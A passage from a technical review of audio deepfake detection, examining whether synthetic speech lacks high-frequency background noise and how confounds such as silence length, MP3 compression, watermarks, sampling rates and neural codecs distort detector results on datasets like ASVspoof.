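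A generator can even learn the noise level as an adjustable setting. *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis* (2018) describes a network trained with noise and echo added to half of most speakers' recordings and to all of two speakers' recordings. The network learned to represent the noise level separately from the voice, so it could generate clean speech even for the two speakers whose training recordings were all noisy. It had modeled the noise, although a user who chose the clean setting would get speech without it.

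Developers may also remove noise deliberately. Nippert's system cuts silences longer than 200 milliseconds from the training data and mildly denoises the vocoder's output. Unusually clean pauses in a synthetic clip may therefore reflect a choice by its developers rather than something the network failed to learn.

Clean training data can also leave a generator unable to produce steady hiss, which makes its noise floor irregular as well as low. *Handling Background Noise in Neural Speech Generation* (2021) describes a generator trained on clean speech that produced choppy sound when its input contained steady background noise. Training on noisy speech improved the results for noisy input but made clean speech much worse.

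### The 2023 study of frequency bands

Salvi and colleagues based their explanation on an earlier study, *Towards Frequency Band Explainability in Synthetic Speech Detection* (Salvi, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2023). They summarise it as showing that the most important frequencies for detection lie above 6 kHz, but its results favour the low frequencies.

They used the ASVspoof 2019 data, training on six attacks and testing on 13 others. Their main detector was a neural network that takes spectrograms as input. They divided the spectrum into five equal bands and trained a separate copy of the network on each, setting everything outside that band to zero.

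| Frequencies | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full spectrum | 0.76 |
| 0–1.6 kHz | 0.86 |
| 1.6–3.2 kHz | 0.72 |
| 3.2–4.8 kHz | 0.72 |
| 4.8–6.4 kHz | 0.62 |
| 6.4–8 kHz | 0.79 |

The lowest band did best, and the highest came second. Both beat the full spectrum, even though it contains all the information in either band. The network trained on the full spectrum probably learned details of the six training attacks that did not carry over to the new ones, so the ranking partly reflects how well each band's traces transfer.

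A second detector, RawNet2, gave a similar result. Its AUC was 0.95 with the full spectrum, 0.98 with only the frequencies below 1.6 kHz, and 0.91 with only those above 6.4 kHz. Salvi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that most artefacts can be detected at low frequencies.

The pattern also fits the noise explanation poorly. Speech gets weaker towards the top of the spectrum, so a missing noise floor should become gradually easier to detect there. Instead, the band from 4.8 to 6.4 kHz was the least useful, and the next band up was much more useful. That jump looks more like the result of a fault close to 8 kHz. A separate analysis, which hid random parts of the spectrogram and measured how the detector's score changed, also pointed to frequencies around 8 kHz, as well as those below 1 kHz.

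The results for individual attacks support the same conclusion. This table gives the share of clips that the spectrogram detector classified correctly for eight of the 13 attacks and for genuine speech.

| Clips | Full spectrum | 0–1.6 kHz | 6.4–8 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| A08 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| A16 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| A19 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| A12 | 31% | 54% | 31% |
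| A13 | 30% | 87% | 53% |
| A15 | 50% | 68% | 36% |
| A18 | 53% | 89% | 45% |
| Genuine speech | 69% | 78% | 71% |

Tak and colleagues had already detected A07, A16 and A19 using only the range from 7.6 to 8 kHz, and they suspected that the traces in these three attacks were band limits. Without those three, the high band caught an average of 62% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 29% of the genuine clips, while the low band caught 79% and wrongly flagged 22%. Much of the high band's success therefore came from attacks for which band limits, rather than missing noise, are a likely explanation.

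This study is also limited as evidence about background noise because Salvi and colleagues cut the silences out of every clip so that the detectors would concentrate on speech. This removed most of the places where background noise can be heard on its own, which is where a generator that ignores noise should be easiest to catch.

### The 2024 study of extracted noise

For the 2024 paper, Salvi and colleagues separated each clip into a speech track and a noise track using two existing networks, SepFormer and a version of Demucs built to clean up speech. They then trained one copy of RawNet2 on the whole clips, one on the speech tracks and one on the noise tracks, again using ASVspoof 2019.

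| Input to the detector | AUC with Demucs | AUC with SepFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Speech track | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Noise track | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The noise track gave the best AUC with both separators, even though a person listening to it would hear little of the speech. The size of its lead depended on the separator. With SepFormer, the noise track was only 0.01 ahead of the speech track, and both did better than the whole clip, so splitting the signal may itself have helped.

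The gap was also smaller when each detector had to label clips as fake or genuine at a fixed threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes and the share of genuine clips classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The noise detector scored 0.83 with Demucs and 0.82 with SepFormer, compared with 0.82 for the detector given the whole clip.

Salvi and colleagues next applied the Demucs versions, without retraining them, to other datasets. FakeOrReal is the one Ahmad and colleagues used, In-the-Wild contains real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet, and ADD 2022 comes from another detection contest.

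| Balanced accuracy | Noise track | Speech track | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeOrReal | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| In-the-Wild | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ASVspoof 2021 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ADD 2022 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

On FakeOrReal and In-the-Wild, the detectors given speech did little better than guessing, while the noise detector was right about 70% of the time. This is the paper's strongest evidence that background sound contains a useful trace. The trace may not come from the generators, though, because the real and fake clips in these collections also differ in source, recording and compression. On ADD 2022, even the noise detector barely beat chance, which suggests that its advantage isn't general.

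The noise detector was also the most sensitive to compression. When Salvi and colleagues compressed the ASVspoof 2019 clips as MP3 files, at 192, 128 and 64 kbit/s, before separating speech from noise, its accuracy fell by 15%. The whole-clip detector lost only 3% and the speech detector hardly changed. The noise and whole-clip detectors had been almost equally accurate before compression, but afterwards the noise detector was clearly worse.

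The researchers expected this drop, because MP3 mainly affects high frequencies and non-speech content. But its effect on non-speech content isn't limited to high frequencies. MP3 encoders discard faint sounds at any frequency if louder sounds mask them, and they add a little noise, which a separator may put in the noise track. The drop shows that the detector relied on easily damaged detail, but not that the detail was in the high band.

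### What the noise track contains

The 2024 paper compares speech with noise but does not compare high frequencies with low ones. A noise track covers the whole spectrum, from electrical hum to hiss near 8 kHz. Connecting the 2024 result to the high band would require filtering the noise tracks and retraining the detector, as the 2023 study did with whole clips.

Separators also make mistakes, which matter most in clean recordings. If a separator leaves 1% of the speech's amplitude in the noise track, this residue is 40 dB below the speech. If the actual background noise is 50 dB below the speech, the noise track contains ten times as much energy from speech as from noise. When Lemercier and colleagues removed noise from very noisy recordings, their squared-error network tended to destroy quiet parts of the speech. A separator that does this may assign those parts to the noise track.

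Faults in synthetic speech could also end up in the noise track. A separator trained on natural voices may treat a vocoder's spikes or metallic edge as noise because they don't sound like speech. The noise track of a fake would then be louder than that of a real recording, even though the generator had produced no background noise. Neither study reports whether the noise tracks of fakes were louder or quieter than those of real recordings. Comparing the average energy of the two above 4 kHz would have shown whether the fakes had too little energy in that range or too much.

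Fricatives are another difficulty for the claim. An "s" is noise produced by turbulent air, and its exact waveform is as unpredictable as microphone hiss. A generator that could not produce unpredictable sound would lose its "s" sounds along with the hiss. Generators do produce fricatives, so they can make noise. Microphone hiss differs from an "s" in that a generator can infer from the text where an "s" belongs and roughly how loud it should be, but the text contains no information about the microphone.

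That difference makes it possible to separate the explanations by measuring pauses and fricatives on their own. If hiss lies 20 dB below an "s", removing all of it makes the "s" only 0.04 dB quieter, while the pauses lose everything. The possible causes therefore predict different patterns above 4 kHz:

| Cause | Pauses | "s" sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generator leaves out background noise | Much too quiet | Nearly normal |
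| Squared error removes unpredictable waveforms | Much too quiet | Much too quiet |
| Band limit | Normal up to the limit, then empty | Normal up to the limit, then empty |
| Vocoder adds spikes | Too loud at certain frequencies | Spikes mostly hidden by the "s" |

The comparison would be most informative for a generator trained on recordings with a known noise level. Retraining it on the same recordings with added hiss would test the claim directly. If the generator does not learn the noise, its pauses should stay equally quiet and the deficit should grow by about as many decibels as the hiss raises the noise floor. If it does, its pauses should become louder too.

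## 2021 to 2026: recording, compression and sampling rate as rival explanations

Real and fake clips in the same dataset have often been processed differently. A real clip may have passed through a volunteer's microphone, an MP3 encoder and an audiobook website, while a fake came directly from a generator. Each of these steps can change the high frequencies, so a consistent difference between real and fake clips may have nothing to do with how generators work. A difference that arises this way is called a confound, and a detector that relies on it has learned a shortcut. From 2021 on, researchers found shortcuts in some of the most widely used datasets of synthetic speech.

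### How a file's history changes its high band

A difference in sampling rate can by itself create a large high-frequency deficit. If audio is generated at 16 kHz and saved at 44.1 kHz, the file has nothing above 8 kHz, while a real recording made at 44.1 kHz does. This may have contributed to the higher spectral centroids that Ahmad and colleagues found in real clips, since they plotted centroids for 44.1 kHz files. It can't fully explain the difference, because the difference persisted in the version re-recorded at 16 kHz, where neither real nor synthetic clips have anything above 8 kHz.

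Compression can have the opposite effect. Many speech datasets, including LJSpeech, come from LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. According to *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset* (2021), LibriVox distributes whole books as MP3 files at 22.05 kHz and single chapters as MP3s at 44.1 kHz and 128 kbit/s. MP3 encoders discard some sounds, which leaves small holes in the spectrogram, many of them at high frequencies. A vocoder that produces smooth spectra may fill these holes, giving its copy more high-band energy than the "real" original.

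Differences between microphones can also cause a high-frequency deficit. If the real clips come from cheap microphones that hiss and the generator was trained on studio recordings, the fakes will have less high-band noise, even if the generator reproduced its training data perfectly.

Several of these differences can even affect file size. Borzì, Giudice and colleagues (2022) found in *Is synthetic voice detection research going into the right direction?* that bitrate was enough for effective detection on the most common spoofing dataset, without deep learning. In a lossless format such as FLAC, which ASVspoof 2019 uses, bitrate depends on how predictable the sound is. Silence and missing high frequencies lower it, and hiss raises it. Bitrate may therefore partly reflect a real difference in noise, but it can't show whether that difference came from the generator, the microphone or the length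 of the pauses.

### Silence in ASVspoof 2019

In ASVspoof 2019, genuine clips have longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes, probably because developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim silences from their training data. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) gave a small neural network only the duration of the silence at the start of each clip, and the network reached an EER of 15.1% on the test data.

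More powerful detectors also relied on the silences. When Müller and colleagues trained RawNet2 on clips with the silences trimmed, its EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Another network's EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test data.

Longer silences also distort a comparison of average spectra. Suppose a frequency bin at 7 kHz holds 20 dB during speech and 0 dB during silence, in real and fake clips alike. If silence takes up 30% of the real clip and 10% of the fake, the mean log spectrum is 14 dB for the real clip and 18 dB for the fake. The fake appears to have a 4 dB surplus, although its speech and silence are at the correct levels. Averaging the energies before converting to decibels reduces the apparent surplus to about 1 dB. In ASVspoof 2019, this effect could hide a true deficit in the fakes.

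Modern front-ends have not removed the problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested WavLM, a large pretrained speech model, by training a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. Trimming silence from only the test clips raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. For attack A10, the increase was 16.7 to 24.3 points, while A17 became slightly easier to detect.

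Trimming removes the content of the silence as well as its duration, and the content can be a legitimate clue. Müller and colleagues point out that recorded silence contains faint background noise, which a text-to-speech system probably can't imitate perfectly. A detector that recognised missing noise would therefore get worse after trimming, as would one that relied on duration. Cutting the silences in real and synthetic speech to the same length, instead of removing them, could separate the two effects.

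### Compression or noise in only one class

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, created shortcuts on purpose. They altered only the genuine clips or only the fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 training data. In the test data they altered either the same class or the opposite one. The table gives EERs for a Gaussian mixture with linear-frequency cepstral coefficients, whose EER on the unaltered data was 7.9%. (The published results for the two neural detectors are identical to each other, which suggests a copying error.)

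| Alteration | Same class in training and test | Opposite class in test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression, 16–256 kbit/s | 0% | 98–100% |
| Added white noise | 0% | 100% |
| Telephone-style coding (μ-law) | 0.4% | 79–82% |
| Non-speech frames set to zero | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% |
| Changed loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

An EER near 100% means the detector almost always ranked genuine clips as more suspicious than fakes. It had learned to recognise MP3 files rather than synthetic speech. The white noise result is just as relevant, because the added noise imitates a dataset in which one class comes from noisier microphones. This noise also stands out most in the high band.

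Loudness had little effect on this detector because turning up the volume adds the same constant to the logarithm of every filter's energy, which changes only the coefficient for q = 0. The same increase would change an average spectrum at every frequency.

### Watermarks on the fakes

Some generators add an inaudible watermark to their output that software can later recognise. Chatterbox, an open text-to-speech system from Resemble AI, does this by default. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) tested how training on watermarked speech affects a detector. They trained two copies of AASIST, a neural detector, on ASVspoof 2019, one on the original clips and the other after adding Chatterbox's watermark to all the fakes. They also trimmed the silences so that the detectors couldn't use them as a shortcut.

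| Watermarked test clips | EER, original training data | EER, watermarked fakes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine clips only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The second detector seemed excellent when every fake had a watermark, but without watermarks it did much worse than the first. It also flagged 58% of watermarked genuine clips as fake, while the first detector flagged 0.3%.

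A commercial detector had a milder form of the same weakness. Adding the watermark to 100 genuine English clips raised its false alarm rate from 4% to 13%, and the vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of watermarked speech. But it caught nearly all fakes with or without the watermark, so it must also have used other traces.

Müller and Debus did not measure where in the spectrum the watermark lies, so their experiment doesn't show that it affects the high band in particular. But anyone who compares the spectra of real speech and Chatterbox's default output will measure the watermark along with the voice. To correct for the watermark, Müller and Debus trained on clips with and without it in both classes, which brought the EER on unmarked clips down to 14.4%, close to the first detector's 13.8%.

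### Band gaps in ASVspoof 5

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 tried to avoid the earlier shortcuts. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) reports that they evened out differences between genuine and fake clips in peak amplitude, total duration and the length of the silences at the start and end. They also replaced the studio recordings of earlier contests with LibriVox audiobooks, which volunteers record at home or at work on their own equipment. This makes the data more realistic, but the genuine speech had already gone through MP3 compression.

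Some of the evaluation clips are empty above 4 kHz and others above 7 kHz. An earlier paper by the organisers, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), explains the gaps above 4 kHz. Four of the 12 test conditions simulate narrowband transmission. For these, the organisers reduced both genuine and fake clips to a sampling rate of 8 kHz, passed them through a codec and converted them back to 16 kHz, so the gap can't be used to tell whether a clip is fake.

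The gaps above 7 kHz probably come from codecs too, because one of the conditions uses the wideband version of AMR, a mobile phone codec designed for frequencies up to about 7 kHz.

*Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* proposes a data augmentation method called Freqmask to prepare a detector for such gaps. Freqmask randomly chooses a limit of 4, 5, 6 or 7 kHz, sets everything above it in a training clip's Fourier transform to zero, and converts the result back to a waveform. An ordinary low-pass filter was less suitable because it left some energy above its limit. The detector combined AASIST with a pretrained speech model, and the test used about 41,000 clips from the evaluation data.

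| Additions to the training data | EER |
|---|---|
| None | 4.10% |
| Echo, noise and music | 1.51% |
| The same, plus low-pass filter | 1.46% |
| The same, plus Freqmask | 1.21% |

Freqmask removed about a fifth of the error that remained after the other additions, but a second setting achieved only 1.37%. Echo, noise and music helped far more. The improvement from Freqmask suggests that missing high frequencies had caused some of the detector's errors, but not that high frequencies are useless when present.

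*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports that passing training clips through random codecs, some with limited bandwidth, did not improve performance. The team suspected that the training data already contained traces of codecs, which is consistent with LibriVox's use of MP3.

### Simple features that fit only one system

Even with these precautions, very simple measurements expose many of the fakes in ASVspoof 5. Pascu, Oneată and colleagues (2024), in *Easy, Interpretable, Effective*, calculated 88 standard features of each clip, such as its loudness and how quickly its spectrum changes. For each of the 16 attacks in the training and development data, they built a detector from the best single feature. The average EER was 15.7%, ranging from 0.8% for A14 to 23.8% for A16.

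For attack A10, the average length of unvoiced segments, in which the vocal cords do not vibrate, helped distinguish fakes from genuine speech. These segments averaged 0.09 seconds in the fakes and 0.18 seconds in genuine speech. This difference can change the average high-band level even if every sound is perfect, because shorter "s" sounds lower the level and shorter pauses raise it.

The features transferred mainly between similar systems. When Pascu and colleagues trained detectors on A09 or A10, which share most of their design, and tested them on either system, the average EER was 9.3%. Between the training attacks and the development attacks, the average was 52.9%, no better than guessing. A difference between real and fake speech could also reverse from one system to another. A detector that had learned from A09 that short unvoiced segments indicate a fake had an EER of 97% on A14.

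These results suggest that each system has its own fingerprint, but data preparation may also contribute. One group of volunteers made the training attacks and another made the development attacks, and they may have processed the audio differently, for example when resampling or trimming it. Either way, a spectral difference found in one system is weak evidence about synthetic speech in general.

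### Telephone calls and lossy codecs

An ordinary telephone call uses a sampling rate of 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4 kHz from both genuine and synthetic voices. If an examiner converts the recording to 16 kHz and compares the upper half of the spectrum, the comparison measures only rounding errors and leakage from the conversion filter.

Wideband calls and lossy music formats keep more of the high band but can alter it. At low bitrates, encoders often remove the highest frequencies or encode them only roughly. AMR's wideband decoder generates the range from 6.4 to 7 kHz from random noise, so genuine mobile phone calls that use it contain some synthetic high-frequency sound.

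Audio from the internet may go through several such steps. The deepfake part of *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) simulates this by compressing clips to MP3, M4A and OGG at about 20 to 320 kbit/s and converting some from one lossy format to another. A trace that disappears after one such conversion is little use for material from social media. The noise detector of Salvi and colleagues had already lost accuracy on MP3 files.

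Detectors can find enough evidence below 4 kHz to work without the high band. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports EERs between 2.9% and 3.5% for ten of ASVspoof 5's codec conditions, three of them narrowband, and 4.5% for the remaining one, a mix of narrowband codecs. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports EERs of 0.10% to 0.29% for a newer commercial detector in three narrowband conditions.

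### Which features survive compression

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, screened 36 simple features on uncompressed clips from ASVspoof 2019. Only four separated real from fake speech by a wide margin, and all four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. In their analysis, the first formant lies between 200 and 1,200 Hz, so a telephone call preserves most of that range.

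Sukhdeve and colleagues then tested detectors on ASVspoof 2021 clips under seven conditions, including mobile and landline calls. The EER of the detector with all 36 features rose from 9.5% on uncompressed development clips to 23.5%, and it varied by 13.1 percentage points between conditions. With only the four formant features, the EER rose from 17.0% to 22.9% and varied by 3.4 points. The smaller detector was more stable but hardly more accurate. The test data also contained 13 unfamiliar attacks, so compression alone does not explain the increases. They caution that the smaller detector's stability may partly reflect how their formant-tracking software behaves on damaged audio.

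The screening also provides some evidence about the deficit itself. The 36 features included eight linear-frequency cepstral coefficients, averaged over each clip. The coefficient for q = 1 roughly compares the lower half of the spectrum with the upper half, so a large deficit should change it. Yet none of these coefficients had an effect size above 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. This corresponds to an AUC of at most

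(1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65

The six attacks as a group therefore had no deficit clearly larger than the normal variation between clips. Individual attacks may still have had one, because a surplus in one attack can cancel a deficit in another.

### Genuine speech sent through neural codecs

Neural codecs make compression harder to distinguish from generation, because the same codec can compress a genuine recording for transmission or produce a generator's waveform.

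Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed genuine and fake clips from three datasets through seven neural codecs. They also tested conventional compression, choosing MP3, AAC or Opus at random for each clip. Their basic detector, which had learned only from uncompressed clips, had these EERs on ASVspoof 2019:

| Test clips | EER |
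|---|---|
| Original | 0.34% |
| Conventional codec, 96 kbit/s | 0.38% |
| Conventional codec, 12 kbit/s | 7.97% |
| DAC, the least harmful neural codec | 0.75% |
| WavTokenizer, the most harmful neural codec | 21.10% |
| Average of the seven neural codecs | 6.92% |

The damage depended far more on the particular codec than on whether it was neural. Abdullah and colleagues did not analyse separate frequency bands, so it is unclear how much of the damage was in the high band.

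Detectors that had learned to treat codec copies of real speech as fakes did much worse. One had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.15% on the original ASVspoof 2019 clips but averaged 30.2% on the neural-codec versions. On FakeOrReal, its EER rose from 1.0% to 51.2%, which is chance level. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that such detectors treat codec traces as a sign of a fake and therefore flag genuine compressed speech. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) had already warned of this risk.

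The explanation is plausible, but an EER can't confirm it. If compression raised the scores of all clips by the same amount, the EER would stay the same, yet a detector with a fixed threshold would flag many more genuine clips. The EER would also rise if compression instead made fakes look more genuine. Testing the explanation requires keeping the threshold chosen for uncompressed clips and counting how many compressed genuine clips exceed it.

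Training on original and compressed versions of the same clips reduced detection errors on compressed audio. With all seven codecs in training, the average EER on compressed FakeOrReal clips fell from 41.9% to 9.8%. On ASVspoof 2019, the average EER on compressed clips fell from 6.9% to 5.2%, but the EER on uncompressed clips rose from 0.34% to 1.13%.

### How strongly a cut-off points to a fake

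Forensic examiners can express the strength of a trace as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(trace | fake) / P(trace | genuine)

A ratio of 1 means the trace is equally common in both classes and therefore worthless as evidence. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of fakes have a cut-off at 7 kHz, and so do 2% of genuine studio recordings. The likelihood ratio is

0.60 / 0.02 = 30

Now suppose the disputed clip came from a messaging app, and that 50% of genuine clips compressed in this way have the same cut-off. The ratio drops to

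0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2

The two calculations differ only in the comparison group. If the other evidence suggested a 10% chance that the clip was fake, a ratio of 30 would raise that chance to 77%, but a ratio of 1.2 would raise it only to 12%.

A strict comparison would also use fakes that had been through the app. If compression adds the cut-off to about half of the fakes that lack it, 80% of compressed fakes will have it. The ratio would then be 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6, which is still very weak evidence.

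The examiner often doesn't know a clip's history. If 30% of genuine clips in similar cases are compressed and the rest are like studio recordings, the cut-off occurs in 0.3 · 50% + 0.7 · 2% = 16.4% of them. If it occurs in 60% of fakes, it is about 3.7 times as common in fakes as in genuine clips. Finding out how a clip was recorded and sent may therefore help more than measuring its spectrum more precisely.

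### Controls for a fair comparison

The real and fake clips should come from matched sources, with the same speakers, similar sentences and the same microphones. Copy synthesis provides this match automatically. For full text-to-speech, researchers can train or adapt the generator on some of a speaker's recordings and compare its output with the speaker's other recordings from the same sessions. They should also switch off any watermark, as Müller and Debus did when they generated speech with six systems for a public test collection.

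Real and synthetic clips need the same sampling rate, but matching rates in the file headers aren't enough, because a clip converted to a higher rate keeps its old band limit. Researchers should find the lowest band limit among all the clips, convert every clip with the same software and compare only the frequencies below that limit.

Codec history is harder to match. If the real clips were already MP3 files, passing real and fake clips through the same MP3 encoder compresses the real ones twice and the fakes only once. Using uncompressed originals avoids the problem. If none exist, researchers can put the fakes through the same sequence of formats and bitrates as the real clips, though that sequence is often unknown for old recordings.

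Loudness must also match, preferably measured on the speech alone, since long silences lower a clip's average level and a single click can determine its peak. The silences should be equally long in both classes, or researchers should analyse them separately.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, test whether a detector still relies on a shortcut by altering clips, for example in the stretches without speech, and observing how the detector responds. A simple check for spectra is to compare two groups of genuine clips that were recorded or processed differently. If they differ by 3 dB above 4 kHz, a 3 dB difference between real and fake clips in that range is not evidence of synthesis.

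## 2024 to 2026: new generator designs and new training data

Many newer speech generators either refine random noise into speech in steps or build speech from the codes of a neural codec. Developers can also change the high band without changing the generator's design, by cleaning the training recordings or raising the sampling rate. Some of these changes raise the high-band level and others lower it. Most published tests of newer generators report only how often detectors catch them.

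### Few steps from noise to speech

Diffusion and flow models turn noise into speech over a number of steps. Each step takes computing time, so developers prefer to use few. The effect on a faint band is easiest to calculate for flow matching. In training, the software mixes a real recording x with noise n,

x_t = (1 − t) · n + t · x

and the network learns the average direction from noise to speech, x − n, for every mixture. To generate speech, the software starts with pure noise at t = 0 and follows these directions to t = 1.

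Suppose the sound in one frequency band follows a bell curve around zero, with an amplitude s times that of the starting noise, and the network has learned the directions perfectly. A step from t to t′ then multiplies the band's amplitude by

[(1 − t)(1 − t′) + t · t′ · s²] / [(1 − t)² + t² · s²]

Multiplying the factors for all the steps and dividing by s gives the error in the finished sound.

| Number of equal steps | Band as strong as the starting noise | Band 20 dB weaker |
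|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silence | Silence |
| 4 | −2.9 dB | −11.0 dB |
| 16 | −0.7 dB | −2.5 dB |

A single step, like training with squared error, gives the average of all possible waveforms, which is silence. With more steps, the strong band recovers first. The weak band stays buried in the noise until t passes 0.91, but with four steps the software last evaluates the network at t = 0.75.

The calculation shows how a deficit can arise, but it doesn't measure the deficit of any real product, whose developers can take smaller steps near the end or train a network specifically for few steps. It also applies only to models that generate the waveform directly, such as the diffusion vocoder DiffWave. Matcha-TTS, a flow-matching system, and Grad-TTS, a diffusion system, generate a mel spectrogram and leave the waveform to a vocoder. If the spectrogram is in decibels, too few steps pull each value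 towards the typical level of its band. The band's average level can then be right while its variation is too small, so it is missing texture.

Imperfect noise removal has the opposite effect. If a diffusion vocoder leaves noise 40 dB below the strongest part of the speech, nobody will notice it there, but in a band where the speech is also 40 dB down, it doubles the energy and produces a 3 dB surplus.

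### Peaks and band limits from codec decoders

In a codec-based generator, a language model predicts a sequence of codes from the text, and the codec's decoder turns them into a waveform. According to *HARP* (2026), a codec typically condenses 320 or 512 samples into each vector, at sampling rates of 24 to 44.1 kHz. At 24 kHz, 320 samples per vector gives 75 vectors per second. The decoder must then upsample by a factor of 320, which is the same problem a vocoder faces. A 24 kHz codec also cannot produce frequencies above 12 kHz, however good the language model is.

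The decoder's layers determine where its spikes appear. *Spectral Codecs* (2024) describes codecs for speech synthesis that use HiFi-GAN's decoder. One of them has upsampling factors of 8, 8, 4 and 2. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, its third layer receives input at 5,512.5 Hz, so spikes could appear at 5,512.5, 11,025 and 16,537.5 Hz. In MelGAN's output, the place to look for a spike is also 5,512.5 Hz.

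Some decoders avoid transposed convolutions. *WavTokenizer* (2024) describes one that predicts a short spectrum for each frame, converts it to a waveform with an inverse Fourier transform and adds up the overlapping frames. This removes one source of spikes but can introduce another. As *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* explains, any part of the predicted spectrum that stays constant repeats with every frame. The decoder of CosyVoice2, a voice-cloning system, starts a new frame every 4 samples at 24 kHz, so the repetition creates a tone at

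24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz

The decoder's last upsampling layer also produces a ripple at 2,000 Hz. If the ripple survives in the predicted spectra, one of its copies falls at 2 · 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. CosyVoice2's recordings have narrow peaks at both frequencies. An examiner who resamples the file to 16 kHz will lose the 10,000 Hz peak. In a decoder that starts a new frame every 320 samples, the tones would be only 75 Hz apart and hard to distinguish from the harmonics of a deep voice.

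### What three codecs do to real speech

In *Unmasking Neural Codecs*, Moussa, Bergmann and Riess (2024) passed real speech through Google's Lyra-V2, Meta's EnCodec and Descript's Improved RVQGAN. Lyra-V2 runs at 16 kHz, and they ran the other two at 24 kHz. They averaged the 4 to 8 kHz spectra of 500 clips.

All three codecs made visible errors in this range, including distinct peaks. EnCodec's errors grew at lower bitrates, while Lyra-V2's were similar at its lowest and highest bitrates. Improved RVQGAN, which has about five times as many parameters as the others, came closest to the originals. The researchers plotted the spectra but did not calculate an average difference in level, so the plots show peaks but do not establish whether the codecs produced too little or too much energy in this range overall.

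Moussa and colleagues also fed the codecs pure tones between 20 and 8,000 Hz and measured how much of the energy came back at the same frequency, which shows whether energy was lost or gained there. The codecs lost energy, and they lost more at higher frequencies. Moussa and colleagues suggest that this is because codecs learn mainly from speech and music, which constrain them more at low frequencies. But some of the lost energy moved to other frequencies. A 1 kHz tone came back with extra energy close to 1 kHz and weaker traces much further away. A measurement over a wide band would still count that energy. Pure tones are also a poor model for hiss or an "s".

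A simple classifier using the logarithm of the spectrum recognised each codec's output with an average accuracy of 91% to 96%. The traces differed between codecs. A classifier trained on Lyra-V2 was right about the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder test with four possible answers (no codec or one of the three), accuracy stayed above 80% after MP3 compression at 32 kbit/s or more, but fell when the researchers lowered the sampling rate.

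All these clips came from real people, so the classifier detected compression rather than fakes. A text-to-speech system that uses the same decoder should still produce similar peaks, because the decoder processes codes the same way whether they came from a recording or a language model.

### Detection rates for each kind of generator

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 against 15 generators, one generator at a time. The vocoders resynthesized real audiobook recordings, and the text-to-speech systems generated speech from the transcripts. For each generator, the table gives the EER of the detector that did best.

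| Generator | Type | Lowest EER |
|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | Early adversarial vocoder | 0.57% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | Early adversarial vocoder | 0.90% |
| Vocos | Newer adversarial vocoder | 17.49% |
| BigVGAN | Newer adversarial vocoder | 25.92% |
| DiffWave | Early diffusion vocoder | 1.00% |
| FastDiff | Early diffusion vocoder | 4.51% |
| RFWave | Newer diffusion vocoder | 23.58% |
| Grad-TTS with HiFi-GAN | Diffusion text-to-speech | 2.31% |
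| Matcha-TTS with HiFi-GAN | Flow-matching text-to-speech | 24.29% |
| MaskGCT | Codec-based text-to-speech | 24.94% |
| FireRedTTS-1S | Codec-based text-to-speech | 30.86% |

These figures are optimistic, because a user would not know in advance which detector to pick. RawBMamba, which did best on Matcha-TTS, had an EER of 47% on DiffWave. Mao and colleagues write that many detectors exceeded 60% on the codec-based systems, but in their results for MaskGCT only two of the eight detectors did, at 62% and 65%. Those two scored the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings, so what they had learned from older fakes made them perform worse than chance.

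Mao and colleagues attribute the results for diffusion vocoders to high-frequency noise, which they say DiffWave and FastDiff leave behind and RFWave suppresses better. They did not measure this noise. Their closest measurement was the average squared difference between the log mel spectrograms of copies and originals, which covers all frequencies and doesn't show whether a copy has too much or too little energy. RFWave was much harder to detect than DiffWave but was further from the originals, scoring 0.0089 against 0.0068. MelGAN and BigVGAN, at opposite ends of the detection results, both scored 0.0007. These scores don't support the explanation, but they don't rule it out either, since a little noise in a faint band may matter to a detector and hardly affect the average. Sun and colleagues also write that vocoders increasingly minimise spectral anomalies, but as a general observation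 without a measurement.

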